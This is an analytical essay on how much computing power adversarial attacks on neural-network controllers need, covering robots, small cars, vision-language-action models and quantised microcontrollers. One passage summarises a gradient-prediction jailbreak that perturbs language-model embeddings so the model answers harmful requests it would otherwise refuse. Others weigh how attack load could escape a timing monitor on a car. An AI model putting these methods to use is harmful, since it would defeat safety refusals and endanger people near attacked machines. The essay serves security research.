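Memory is the first limit for larger networks. *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs* (2025) describes a microcontroller that retrains, on its own, a network that estimates distances from a camera image. Retraining needs 2.56 megabytes of memory and the chip has only 1.5, so some of the data goes to a slower memory chip on the same board. The TrainDeeploy system of Wang and colleagues reached 11 training updates a second on a simulated chip with a small built-in accelerator. It kept the network's first layers fixed, so the backward pass stopped before it reached the pixels, and an attack would have to continue it to the pixels. A Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer,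 has more memory, and the experiments in *Beyond Low-rank Decomposition* (2025) include ordinary backpropagation on one with 128 images at a time.

An attacker doesn't need a laptop to attack a small controller if speed is no concern. This matters mainly for attackers whose code runs on the machine itself or on a device hidden near it. They still face the obstacle that many embedded chips run networks in low-precision integer arithmetic, while Wang and colleagues note that training generally requires floating-point numbers to be stable. An attack that uses only the sign of each derivative may tolerate more rounding than training does, but the training experiments don't test that.

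### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek and colleagues, who work at Spotify, try to do without the backward pass altogether. While a network processes an input, it produces intermediate results known as hidden states. Ciosek and colleagues collect hidden states and the matching input gradients for a set of training examples, then fit a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the hidden state:

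predicted gradient = M · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, and M and b come from linear regression. To attack a new input, the attacker runs the network as far as that layer, applies the formula and takes an FGSM step along the predicted signs. The paper proves that a linear formula is the best possible predictor for an idealised, infinitely wide network under certain statistical assumptions, but the evidence for real networks is experimental.

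The tests used three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The attacks altered the numbers that represent each word inside the model to try to make it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. On the 4-billion-parameter model, prediction raised the number of attempts from 5.1 to 60.5 a second. By the count above, dropping the backward pass would only double the speed. Much of the remaining speedup presumably comes from stopping the forward pass early. Running only the first quarter of the layers, with no backward pass, takes an eighth as many operations as a full gradient step.

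The attacks also became weaker. The one-step attack's success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8% of prompts, although successful attacks per second still rose from 0.65 to 4.11. With ten steps, attacks using exact gradients succeeded on 35.6% of prompts and those using predicted gradients on 3.9%, probably because the errors accumulate from step to step. On a second set of prompts, the one-step attack using predicted gradients failed every time against two of the three models. Ciosek and colleagues found that, for one of the models, the signs of the predicted and exact gradients matched 59% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a linear model with weights of equal size, 61% agreement would produce only 22% of the full FGSM effect.

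Training the predictor also takes time, because it requires exact gradients. In one set of experiments, training took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the method saved time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked inputs. This work didn't test a controller, but one that issues 50 commands a second would get through that many readings in under a minute, so an attacker with the weights and some recordings might find the training worthwhile. However, throughput is a more suitable measure for an attacker who has thousands of prompts to try and needs only some to succeed than for one trying to crash a single drone, who cares more about how strong each change is. Prediction would also save little time on a small controller, where the backward pass it avoids takes microseconds.

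### Hardware used against vision-language-action models

The number of operations needed to attack a large robot model suggests using graphics processors, and researchers do use them. The experiments in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, which include FGSM and ten-step PGD against OpenVLA, took about 635 hours of A100 time for 909 runs, or about 42 minutes per run. Each run covers many simulated robot tasks, so a single attack takes less time than that.

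*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports more useful numbers, for an attacker who knows OpenVLA's visual encoder but not the language model behind it. PGD pushes the encoder's output away from what the clean image would produce, so the rest of the model works from distorted features. On simulated tasks, the models failed 23.5% of the time without an attack. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 4/255, they failed 90.7% of the time after four steps per image and 100% after six. The attack ran on one H100, a newer data-centre processor than the A100, and used about 17 gigabytes of its memory, mostly to hold the model. Each step took about 0.06 seconds.

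The encoder has about 600 million parameters, so by the token rule a step through it alone takes roughly 0.6 trillion FLOPs, less than a tenth of what the full model takes. At 20 billion FLOPs a second, each step takes 30 seconds, and the six steps for one image take three minutes. A laptop could therefore compute this attack for a single recorded image, or for a few dozen in an afternoon.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* reports a similar saving for models that interpret images but do not control robots. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, attacks through the full model used 44% to 47% of the memory, and attacks through the encoder alone used 13% to 16%. Against one model, the encoder attack succeeded in about 100 seconds, while the attack through the full model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

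A consumer graphics card may also be enough. *AirflowAttack* (2026), which targets models that interpret infrared images taken from above, computes a universal perturbation in 800 steps on a single RTX 4090 gaming card. It uses less than 22 gigabytes of memory, though it optimises the perturbation on smaller surrogate models. The 17 gigabytes that Zhang and colleagues report would fit on the same card.

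Patches that must work across a set of tasks take much longer. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier method called UADA needs about 15 hours on an H100 to produce one patch for OpenVLA. If the H100 sustained 10 trillion FLOPs a second, the rate their own timing implies, the same work would take the laptop core in the table about ten months. At 100 trillion, which is plausible for a job that processes 16 images at a time, it would take nearly nine years. Eight fast cores would cut the time to between two weeks and five months, which is possible in principle but longer than most attackers would wait.

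They would not have to buy an accelerator either. *Mind the Spike* (2026) reports 218,259 attack steps against vision-language models in about 23 hours on an NVIDIA B200, which is newer than the H100. Those attacks would cost about $150 at the median rental price in September 2026, $6.79 an hour. Fifteen hours at the same rate would cost about $100.

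## Whether the attack must keep pace with the controller

Dividing an operation count by a processor's speed gives a time, but that time only stops an attacker who has to finish before the controller acts again. Tekgul and Marchal define the deadline for such an attacker as:

T_max = 1 / (frame rate) − response time

The response time is how long the victim takes to run its network on an observation and carry out the resulting action. The victim needs this time between observations, so T_max is a little shorter than the gap between two observations.

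### Games and walking robots

Tekgul and Marchal tested attacks against this deadline on the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Freeway. For each game they trained one agent with DQN, which produces a deep Q-network, and one each with PPO and A2C, which learn a policy directly. All three agents use DeepMind's network design, presumably the 2015 version, for which a gradient step takes 37 million FLOPs. They also attacked PPO agents that other researchers had trained to control two simulated robots, Walker2d (a pair of legs) and Humanoid.

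The attacker computes the universal perturbation for a game from the recorded episode described earlier, keeping the states where the estimated values of the actions are most spread out. The perturbation r starts at zero, and the attacker goes through the states one at a time. If adding r already changes the victim's action, the attacker moves on. If not, an existing method called DeepFool looks for the smallest extra change that would do so:

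Δr = (|d| / ‖w‖²) · w

Here d is the difference in estimated value between the chosen action and a rival action, w is the gradient of the rival's value minus the chosen action's value, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the values changed linearly with the input, this would be the shortest change that made the two values equal. They don't, so DeepFool repeats the step until the action changes. The attacker adds the result to r, trims r to the perturbation budget and goes on to the next state. The search ends when r changes the action in 95% of the states, or after a set number of passes. The robots have no list of actions to compare, so the attacker instead looks for a change that lowers the network's estimate of future reward.

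The table gives the times Tekgul and Marchal report. For Pong, the universal perturbation is the version with a separate pattern for each of the four input frames.

| Task and agent | Deadline | FGSM, online | Universal perturbation, offline | Universal perturbation, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 16.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 36 s | 0.027 ms |
| Pong, PPO | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 42 s | 0.027 ms |
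| Pong, A2C | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 11 s | 0.027 ms |
| Walker2d, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.31 ms | 9 s | 0.029 ms |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.35 ms | 36 s | 0.024 ms |

FGSM met every deadline, with 7 to 25 times as much time available as it needed. Tekgul and Marchal did not use PGD as a baseline, but each PGD step takes about as long as FGSM. About 12 steps would therefore fit within the deadline for the DQN agent in Pong, 7 for the other two Pong agents and more than 20 for the robots. The claim that iterative attacks are too slow to run live looks wrong for networks this small, at least if the attacker has the weights and can iterate on a private copy.

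One earlier attack averages the gradients over the first states of each episode and takes the sign of the result, as FGSM does with a single gradient. In Pong this took 5.3 seconds, more than 300 times the deadline. When Tekgul and Marchal did this calculation beforehand on a recorded episode, the work left to do during the attack took 0.027 milliseconds. That time is nearly the same for Pong's 28,224 input values as for a robot's much shorter list of readings, so most of it is probably software overhead.

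Tekgul and Marchal give the attacker only one frame in Pong, although the agent chooses a new action every fourth frame, or about every 67 milliseconds. That limit is right for an attacker who has to alter each frame before the victim stores it. FGSM computes the changes to all four frames together, so in Pong the problem of stored clean frames, mentioned earlier, remains however fast the attacker's processor is. Tekgul and Marchal repeat this objection for the robots, though each input there is a single observation, with no older ones to rewrite.

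In Pong, the prepared attack did as much damage as the live one. With a budget of 0.01, both FGSM and the universal perturbation cut the DQN agent's score from 21, a perfect win, to −21 in all ten games. Attacks on the robots needed a larger budget, about 0.2, to be effective, while the times in the table are for a budget of 0.02. FGSM takes the same time at any budget, but the offline search might not.

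The machine Tekgul and Marchal describe had two 12-core Intel Xeon processors and an NVIDIA Quadro P5000 graphics card, but they don't say which ran the timed attacks. The times are consistent with either. Doing 37 million FLOPs in 1.3 milliseconds means 28 billion a second, which one or two good processor cores can manage, and a graphics card could take just as long because of its fixed delays. The difference matters little for these tasks, because even at 20 billion FLOPs a second, the modest laptop speed assumed earlier, the same gradient takes about 2 milliseconds, an eighth of the deadline.

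### Two small cars

An attacker has much less time to spare against a camera-based driving network than against the Atari network. Nguyen and colleagues used two small research cars, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, that follow a road using ResNet-18. A gradient step on this network takes almost 200 times as many operations as one on the Atari network. The camera supplies 30 frames a second, and the car's software crops each frame and shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels. The network then predicts a target point on the road ahead, and a simple controller steers towards it. Nguyen and colleagues set a limit of 33 milliseconds for running the network and 100 milliseconds from camera to motor.

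The experiments covered five classes of attack. FGSM and PGD alter the image just before it reaches the network. Man-in-the-middle attacks add noise to the camera image, replace it with a synthetic one, or overwrite the steering command after the network produces it. Denial-of-service attacks delay or drop frames. The phantom attack uses a projector beside the track to display false lane lines on the road. Each attack had ten runs, each with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. Steering deviation is the average distance from the normal steering value, in the controller's own units.

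| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Fall in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| FGSM | 0.272 | +23.8% | 21.1% |
| PGD, ten steps | 0.419 | +3,360% | 68.5% |
| Noise added to image | 0.196 | +8.4% | 1.2% |
| Synthetic image | 0.342 | +9.0% | 0.8% |
| Steering command overwritten | 0.723 | +2.1% | 0.3% |
| Frames delayed | 0.067 | +1,317% | 75.4% |
| Frames dropped | 0.083 | +25.3% | 74.8% |
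| False lane lines projected | 0.274 | −6.5% | −4.0% |

All these measurements come from the Yahboom, which carries an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, a small computer with a built-in graphics processor. In an analysis of the algorithms, Nguyen and colleagues also state that FGSM requires about 2.3 times as much computation as normal operation and ten-step PGD about 23 times as much. These figures don't match the measurements, in which FGSM took 1.24 times the normal processing time and PGD about 35 times.

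The measurements are also hard to reconcile. PGD took ten steps to FGSM's one, so it should have added about ten times as much delay, but it added 141 times as much. Nguyen and colleagues mention that frames queue up while PGD is running, which may account for part of the difference. The measure is also noisy, since for delayed frames the standard deviation of the change in processing time is larger than the average.

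The study also states that boards with a graphics processor perform attacks 3 to 5 times better than boards without one. Both cars have a graphics processor, and the study lists no board that lacks one, so it reports no test of this claim. A factor of that size would not be surprising if the comparison were with a fast multi-core desktop processor, but the gap could be much larger with the weak processors on many embedded boards.

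The PGD settings also make the attack's effect on steering hard to interpret. The budget was 1 in the network's normalised units, or roughly 57 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image, which is easily visible. PGD started from a random point within that budget and took ten steps of 0.01, so the gradients could move each value by at most 0.1. Most of the change to the image was therefore random noise. Delay alone probably didn't cause the larger steering error, since delaying the frames without altering them cut the frame rate further but changed the steering much less.

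Three lines of the car's log, recorded with the attack switched off, give a better idea of the deadline. Processing took between 17 and 22 milliseconds a frame, and the frames were 54 and 62 milliseconds apart, or about 17 a second rather than the intended 30. By Tekgul and Marchal's definition, an attacker would have about 14 milliseconds at the intended frame rate and about 40 at the logged one. A gradient step on ResNet-18 takes 0.4 seconds on the modest laptop core, far too slow for either. Eight fast cores would need about 18 milliseconds a step, so they could finish one in time at the logged rate but not at the intended one. Ten steps would take about 180 milliseconds, which is too long at either rate.

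An accelerator therefore helps an attacker who wants to compute a new change for every camera frame that a network this size processes. The accelerator can be small. If the log is typical, FGSM added 4 or 5 milliseconds per frame on the Yahboom, whose computer fits inside a small robot.

### Reusing a change across frames

The attacker has more time if one perturbation works for several frames. Kos and Song (2017) tested this in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, on an agent that played Pong from images of 42 by 42 pixels. Computing an FGSM perturbation at every tenth frame and adding it to only that frame did little harm. Adding it to the next nine frames as well was as effective as computing a new perturbation for every frame, and took a tenth of the gradient computation.

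It doesn't follow that a live attacker has ten times as long. In a simulator the game waits, so the perturbation is ready for the very frame it was computed from and is at most nine frames old when the next one replaces it. On a real machine, an attacker who needs m frames to compute a perturbation starts using it when it is already m frames old, and is still using it m − 1 frames later:

greatest age = 2m − 1 frames

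The greatest age stays at nine only if m is at most five, so the experiment supports extending the attacker's time about fivefold. For the cars, that would give an attacker five frames at 30 frames a second, or 167 milliseconds, which is close to the 180 milliseconds that eight fast cores need for ten steps of PGD.

Pong is a favourable case for reusing a perturbation because most of the screen stays the same from one frame to the next, whereas the whole picture shifts when a car turns. Nguyen and colleagues applied PGD at every third frame to save computation, but they don't describe reusing the result on the two frames in between. If they left those two frames clean, they used the arrangement that did badly in Pong.

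### Attacking only at chosen moments

Kos and Song also tried timing the attack with the agent's value function, an estimate of future reward that the network choosing its actions also produces. The attacker added an FGSM perturbation only when the value rose above 1.4, meaning that the agent was close to scoring. This took about 120 perturbations per episode. Perturbing every tenth frame instead took about 125 and was much less effective.

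Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, applied the same idea to a controller that steers one aircraft through simulated traffic. It reads 20 numbers describing its own aircraft, the three nearest others and the destination, and chooses among nine combinations of turning and changing speed. One network estimates the value of each choice for safety and another its value for reaching the destination. The attacker converts the safety values into probabilities and attacks when the gap between the largest and the smallest is above a threshold:

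p = (largest probability) − (smallest probability) > β

A large gap means choosing the wrong manoeuvre would matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues report that attacking only when the gap was large caused as many collisions as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many attacks. Their aim was to avoid detection. Computing power would hardly limit anyone attacking this controller, because each network has about 13,000 weights by its listed layer sizes, so computing a gradient takes microseconds.

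Attacking only at chosen moments reduces the total computation and the number of altered inputs. But the attacker still has to run the network on every observation to know when to strike, and then has no more time than before to compute the gradient. Meeting the deadline is, if anything, more important, because a late perturbation misses the moment that made the attack worthwhile. For an attacker with a slow processor, the method makes most sense with a perturbation computed in advance, because the only online work is then one forward pass and one addition.

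### Patterns prepared beforehand

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four recent driving planners, networks that use camera images to score a fixed set of possible paths and return the one with the highest score. Their loss function favors paths that continue forward regardless of other traffic, leave the lane or brake suddenly. They computed both live changes and ones prepared in advance on a single NVIDIA RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card, so the two can be compared directly.

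Computing a change for one specific image took 1 to 2 seconds, using 20 steps of PGD and altering each pixel by at most 8/255. Bouzidi and colleagues describe this attacker as someone who intercepts the camera feed before it reaches the driving system. If the planner chose a new path ten times a second, the computation would take at least ten times too long. The collision rates they report for this attack, between 26% and 51%, are therefore for an attacker who has as long as necessary for each image.

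The prepared attack was a single patch meant to work in many scenes. Computing it took 10 to 15 minutes, depending on the planner. Bouzidi and colleagues inserted the patch digitally into the images, covering half the outline of a nearby vehicle, and did not print it or drive past it. They varied its angle and size during the optimisation so that it wouldn't depend on one viewpoint.

Across all the recorded drives, the patch raised the collision rate of the most vulnerable planner, DiffusionDrive, from 1.3% to 13.6%, while a patch with a random pattern raised it to 2.2%. A live attack, which changed each image separately, raised it to 38.4%. Preparing the patch in advance explains only part of this gap, because the patch could alter only the area of one vehicle, while the live attack could alter every pixel of the front camera's image. The patch had little effect on another planner, GTRS-DP,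 whose collision rate rose from 9.3% to 10.7%.

Someone without a graphics card could have computed this patch. The RTX 3060 can do at most about 13 trillion FLOPs a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Even if it had run at that rate for the full 10 to 15 minutes, eight fast processor cores would finish the same work in 5 to 8 hours, and the modest laptop core in less than a week. The card almost certainly ran below its peak, so the true times would be shorter. Both are far less than the months needed for the OpenVLA patch discussed earlier.

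A printed patch can't change once the attacker has put it up. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a device without this limit, EvilEye, which sits in front of the victim's camera. A small screen shows a pattern of coloured dots, and half-silvered glass reflects it into the lens while letting the scene through. The attacker stores one pattern for each type of traffic sign, and the device selects the pattern using a second sensor, such as another camera or a GPS receiver with a map of signs. In the paper's tests, switching between patterns worked considerably better than a single pattern for all signs.

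The attack targeted networks that recognise traffic signs, so a wrong classification affects the steering or brakes only through the software that acts on it. Han and colleagues tested the device indoors and outdoors with a Raspberry Pi camera and miniature signs about 3 centimetres across.

They computed the patterns on a machine with four RTX A5000 graphics cards and don't report how long this took, but their settings allow an estimate. Each pattern took up to 500 passes over 1,000 images, or 500,000 gradients. For the smallest of the three target networks, ResNet-50, that is about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or six to seven hours on eight fast cores.

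The preparation took more computation than optimising the pattern. A colour on the screen changes by the time it reaches the camera's sensor, so Han and colleagues trained another network to predict the difference. They photographed 10,000 random patterns and trained on 8,000 of them for 1,000 passes, which makes 8 million training examples counting repeats, compared with 500,000 gradients for one pattern. For anyone repeating this attack on a laptop, the model of the screen and camera would be a bigger obstacle than the attack itself. The training also has no deadline, but it must be repeated for a different camera.

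### Where the computation runs

The attacker can do this work on their own machine, on a device added between the scene and the network, or on the victim's processor.

When attackers use their own machine, the only limit on a prepared attack is how much computing power they can afford. A live attack must also move data to and from that machine before the deadline. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 150 kilobytes, and sending it over a 100-megabit link takes 12 milliseconds. Sending it out and back would take longer than the 14 milliseconds available on the Yahboom at its intended frame rate. A faster link or compression would shorten this, though compression may also erase small changes to pixels. The problem is smaller if the robot already sends its images over a network. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attacker who relays the traffic between such a robot and its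 controlling computer, altering images or commands on the way. The images pass through the attacker's machine anyway, and the victim's processor does no extra work.

A device in the sensor path has almost no transmission delay but must be small and use little power. Han and colleagues doubted that embedded hardware on sale at the time could generate their patterns live, so EvilEye only displays stored ones. The measurements on the Yahboom suggest that this limit depends on the task. A computer like the car's own can compute an FGSM step on ResNet-18 in a few milliseconds, but that is much less work than optimising a pattern that has to work across changes in light, distance and angle. A device that intercepts the digital image must also either hold the frame back while it computes, which makes every command late, or let the frame through and apply the change to a later one.

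If the attacker's code runs on the victim's processor, it needs neither extra hardware nor a communication link. Memory is not much of an obstacle on a computer like the Yahboom's, where Nguyen and colleagues found that memory use peaked at 178 megabytes with PGD running and 95 without it. However, the extra load may reveal the attack. Nguyen and colleagues suggest watching for a surge in processing time, a collapse in frame rate and oscillating steering, which together would point to PGD. The software could then abandon any computation that overran its time limit. They did not build or test such a monitor.

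PGD would be hard to hide from a monitor that tracks processing time. FGSM would be harder to detect because it added 24% to the average processing time, and the three clean frames in the log already differed by more than that, from 17 to 22 milliseconds. The monitor would need to average over many frames to detect FGSM, and the frame rate, which fell by a fifth, might be a better signal.

A prepared perturbation is harder still to detect this way, because preparing it in advance removes most of the extra load. Adding it took Tekgul and Marchal 0.027 milliseconds, less than 0.2% of the deadline in Pong. The effect may be somewhat larger on the cars, where adding noise to the image, a similar operation, raised processing time by 8.4%, though generating the noise may account for much of that.

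## What it costs to attack without the network's weights

The attacks timed so far use the network's weights to compute gradients. A black-box attacker usually has to query the network instead. Each query runs on the victim's hardware, so the attacker can't speed it up with a faster processor and mostly needs time with the device.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

To estimate a derivative by finite differences, the attacker raises one input by a small amount s, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

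∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + s · eᵢ) − L(x − s · eᵢ)) / 2s

Here eᵢ is a list of zeros with a one in position i, so only that input changes. Each input takes two queries, so a network with n inputs takes 2n.

In the worked example, the drone controller has x = (0.10, 0.04) and s = 0.01. Raising and then lowering the height error by s gives commands of 0.16 and 0.12, and doing the same to the climb rate gives 0.125 and 0.155. The derivatives are therefore 0.04 / 0.02 = 2.0 and −0.03 / 0.02 = −1.5, which are the controller's weights. Because this controller is linear, the attacker can learn all of it from four queries. For a network with hidden layers, 2n queries give the gradient at only one input, so each further step of PGD needs another 2n.

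Without the weights, an attacker can estimate the gradient by querying the network twice for each input value. An exact gradient takes about as many operations as two forward passes, so for a network with n input values, the estimate takes about n times as many operations as the exact gradient. One estimate takes 10 queries for the ACAS Xu network, which has five input values, and 56,448 for the Atari network, which has 28,224. At 50 queries a second, that is 0.2 seconds for ACAS Xu and 19 minutes for the Atari network, where ten steps of PGD would take more than three hours.

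Attackers can use fewer queries when the controller's input is an image. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019) observed that large derivatives tend to cluster in one part of a picture. Their method tests some pixels at random, then the neighbours of any pixel with a large derivative, and repeats. Estimating the derivative for every pixel of an 84 by 84 picture takes 14,112 queries. Their method used about 1,200 after ten rounds and 5,900 after a hundred, and in the driving simulator TORCS it did about as much damage as the full estimate.

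Xiao and colleagues still consider both versions too slow to run on every frame. Instead, they average the estimated gradients over some early frames and add the resulting change to all later ones. In TORCS this worked reasonably well when they used the 12 of the first 60 frames where the choice of action mattered most. At 5,900 queries per frame, that comes to about 71,000 queries, or 24 minutes at 50 a second. For an image, thousands of forward passes take far longer than one backward pass, so Xiao and colleagues can't be right to suggest that avoiding the backward pass can make finite differences faster than FGSM.

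All the queries used to estimate one gradient must start from the same input, and a moving vehicle never repeats a reading exactly. The attacker therefore needs a stationary unit that accepts recorded sensor data. If the controller has a memory, the attacker must also reset it between queries. For most controllers, then, an attacker can use finite differences to prepare an attack on a bench but not to compute one live.

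The method also needs outputs that respond to small changes in the input. Suppose the attacker can read the drone's command only to the nearest 0.1. The readings of 0.16 and 0.12 become 0.2 and 0.1, and the estimated derivative is 5 instead of 2. If the height error is 0.12 instead of 0.10, both readings round to 0.2 and the estimate is zero.

Many embedded networks have this problem because they are quantised, meaning they store weights and intermediate results as integers, usually of 8 bits, to save memory and power. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, estimated gradients for a small image classifier and found that 70% of the derivatives were zero at full precision and 88% in the 8-bit version. An attack based on finite differences cut the full-precision network's accuracy from 88.3% to 24.7%, but left the 8-bit network's accuracy unchanged at 87.5%. A larger s would probably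 produce fewer zeros but make the derivative less accurate.

### Using processing time instead of the output

A device that outputs only a label gives the attacker very little information per query, because a small change to the input rarely changes the label. In *Timing Black-Box Attacks*, Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino (2021) got more information from each query by measuring how long the network took to process the input.

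On the tested microcontrollers, the ReLU function took two clock cycles longer for a positive number than for a negative one, or 17 nanoseconds at 120 MHz. The total processing time therefore depends on how many neurons are active, and in simulations, activating more neurons tended to make the network misclassify. The attacker raises and lowers each pixel in turn, times both queries, and keeps the change whose query took longer.

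This again takes two queries per input value, so one pass over a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels takes 1,568 queries, and trying three sizes of change takes 4,704. Nakai and colleagues compare this with 23,000 to 300,000 queries for earlier attacks that use only the label. Their timing figures imply about 0.2 seconds per query, so attacking one digit takes roughly a quarter of an hour. If the measurements were noisier, the attacker would have to repeat queries.

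Across 1,000 images of digits, the attack had to change each pixel by an average of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for random noise. Both changes are large enough for a person to notice. The attack did no better than random noise on a Jetson Nano, which has a graphics processor, or on Google's Coral Edge TPU, probably because both accelerators compute many neurons at once. A small software change that made the ReLU take the same time for every input also protected the victim's device. It added 56 bytes of code and about 2 microseconds per run.

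### Searching without a gradient

Some attacks don't estimate a gradient. In differential evolution, the attacker maintains a population of candidate changes, creates new ones by adding the difference between two of them to a third, and keeps the most harmful.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to four networks that predict pressure and flow in a heat exchanger of the kind designed for advanced nuclear reactors. Each network takes 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat entering at 100 points along the wall. The attacker could alter a few inputs by up to one standard deviation, within physically possible limits. One attack took about two minutes on a graphics processor.

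By altering three inputs, the search shifted the prediction by at least 30% in 94.5% of cases for the most vulnerable network and in 13% to 25% for the other three. Random changes succeeded in 1% of cases against the most vulnerable network, though they had only 50 tries per case and the search presumably had many more. Roy and colleagues emphasise that every successful attack on a single input passed a standard check for unusual outputs. But none of the successful three-input attacks on the most vulnerable network passed it.

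The target here is a digital twin, a model that tracks a physical system. Unlike a controller, it sends no commands, so a wrong prediction causes harm only if an operator or another system acts on it. The experiment is still a useful guide to the effort involved, because a controller might well have about a hundred inputs too. Finite differences would need 204 queries for each gradient of such a network. Two minutes is much too long for an attack computed within a control period, but short for one prepared in advance. The researchers presumably ran the target network on their graphics processor, whereas an attacker who could reach only the twin's inputs would have to wait for the plant's computer to process each query.

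### Training a surrogate

Finite differences and gradient-free search must be rerun for each new input, unless the attacker settles for a universal perturbation. An attacker who uses a surrogate model queries the target many times to collect responses for training, but needs no further queries after that.

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, tested such an attack on 8-bit networks small enough to fit on a microcontroller. Their attacker has temporary physical access to the device, replaces its camera with a second microcontroller that supplies images, and reads only the predicted label. The attacker has suitable images and knows that the network is quantised, but doesn't know its design or weights.

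The attackers sent each target network 50,000 images and used its answers to train surrogates, which were much larger networks that had already learned from a public collection of photographs. One target sorted small photographs into ten classes, and the surrogates agreed with it on 82.7% to 83.8% of images. The other target detected whether a picture contained a person, and the surrogates agreed with it on 79.4% to 82.1% of images. The second result is less impressive because random guesses between two answers would agree with the target about half the time.

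Huckelberry and colleagues then computed attacks on the surrogates, altering each pixel by at most 8/255, and tested the altered images on the targets. On the ten-class network, PGD cut accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% and FGSM cut it to 50.0%. The person detector was much more resistant, with accuracy falling only from 86.1% to 73.4% under FGSM, the more effective attack against it.

The time estimates for all 50,000 queries come from timing 1,000 on each of three boards. The slowest board would take 3.4 hours with the ten-class network, and the fastest would take half an hour with either network. The camera interface limited the fastest board's speed by supplying at most 30 images a second, so a faster computer on the attacker's side could not have shortened that half hour.

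The attacker's own processor matters only for training the surrogate. Huckelberry and colleagues don't name the computer they used, but their settings allow an estimate. They trained for ten passes over the 50,000 images, or 500,000 training examples. Training ResNet-50, one of the surrogates, on images of 32 by 32 pixels would therefore take about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or three to four hours on the modest laptop core assumed earlier. If they enlarged the images to 224 by 224, training would take a week on that core or about nine hours on eight fast cores. A graphics processor would save time, but the attacker could manage without one.

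They compare it with the Square Attack, a search method that changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. By their timings, the search would take 9.3 hours on the fastest board, which implies about a million queries, or 1,000 for each of 1,000 test images. An attacker altering a single image could therefore finish in about half a minute by searching on the device, while using a surrogate saves time only after about 50 images. However, the Square Attack needs the network's confidence in each class, which such devices rarely output. Like a confidence score, a controller's command is a number, so in this respect it gives an attacker more information than a label does.

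An attacker can use recordings of a controller in normal operation instead of querying it. At 50 commands a second, 50,000 pairs of readings and commands take about 17 minutes to collect. But consecutive readings are nearly alike, and the recording would contain few of the unusual situations in which an attack does the most harm. Xiao and colleagues trained surrogates to imitate a driving agent in TORCS and found that attacks computed on them worked better than attacks computed on independently trained agents. However, they had the agent's value estimate for every action, which gives much more information than the chosen action alone.

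Transfer can also fail. Roy and colleagues took changes to a single input that had worked on their most vulnerable network and tried them again. On that network 83% of them worked, but on the other three only 2% to 6% did. All four networks had learned the same task and were about equally accurate, but none had been trained on another's answers, as a surrogate is trained on the target's.

### Why quantisation stops some attacks and not others

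Huckelberry and colleagues say their result contradicts Costa and Pinto, who concluded that attacks computed on full-precision networks transfer poorly to quantised ones and offered two explanations for this.

Quantisation shift is the effect of rounding on the change itself. Rounding erases a change to a pixel if it is smaller than half a rounding step, and enlarges it to a full step if it is slightly more than half. Gradient misalignment occurs because rounding also alters the weights and intermediate results, so the direction of change that most harms the original network may not be the one that most harms the quantised version.

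To measure misalignment, Costa and Pinto converted the integers back to ordinary numbers and compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.99 for one of their three networks and 0.00 for the other two. The zeros are hard to believe, because the 16-bit versions also scored 0.00, and 16-bit rounding barely changes a network. PGD also worked equally well on the full-precision and 16-bit versions of one of the networks that scored 0.00.

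Their transfer results for the ten-class photographs are more informative. The average change in this table is calculated by spreading the total change they report over the 3,072 numbers in each image. The other columns show how accurate each version remained under attack.

| Attack | Average change per number | Full precision | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.0010 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
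| Carlini–Wagner, smallest overall change | 0.0010 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0030 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest maximum change | 0.0044 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |

Ordinary images have brightness steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. If the 8-bit network's input uses the same steps, rounding erases any change below 0.002. On average, the two attacks that transferred badly changed each number by half that amount, while the two that transferred well changed it by more than 0.002. AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including versions of PGD, did almost as much damage to the 8-bit network as to the original.

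Input rounding can't be the whole explanation, because DeepFool also lost much of its effect on the 16-bit network, whose rounding steps are far smaller. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary between two classes, so a slight shift in that boundary can make the attack fail.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Huckelberry and colleagues let FGSM and PGD change each pixel by up to 8/255, or eight brightness steps, and neither attack stops at the decision boundary, so the changes are large enough to survive rounding. Neither study tested this explanation, but it also fits the results for Huckelberry and colleagues' full-precision ten-class network. PGD reduced that network's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, almost the same drop as for the 8-bit version. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware.

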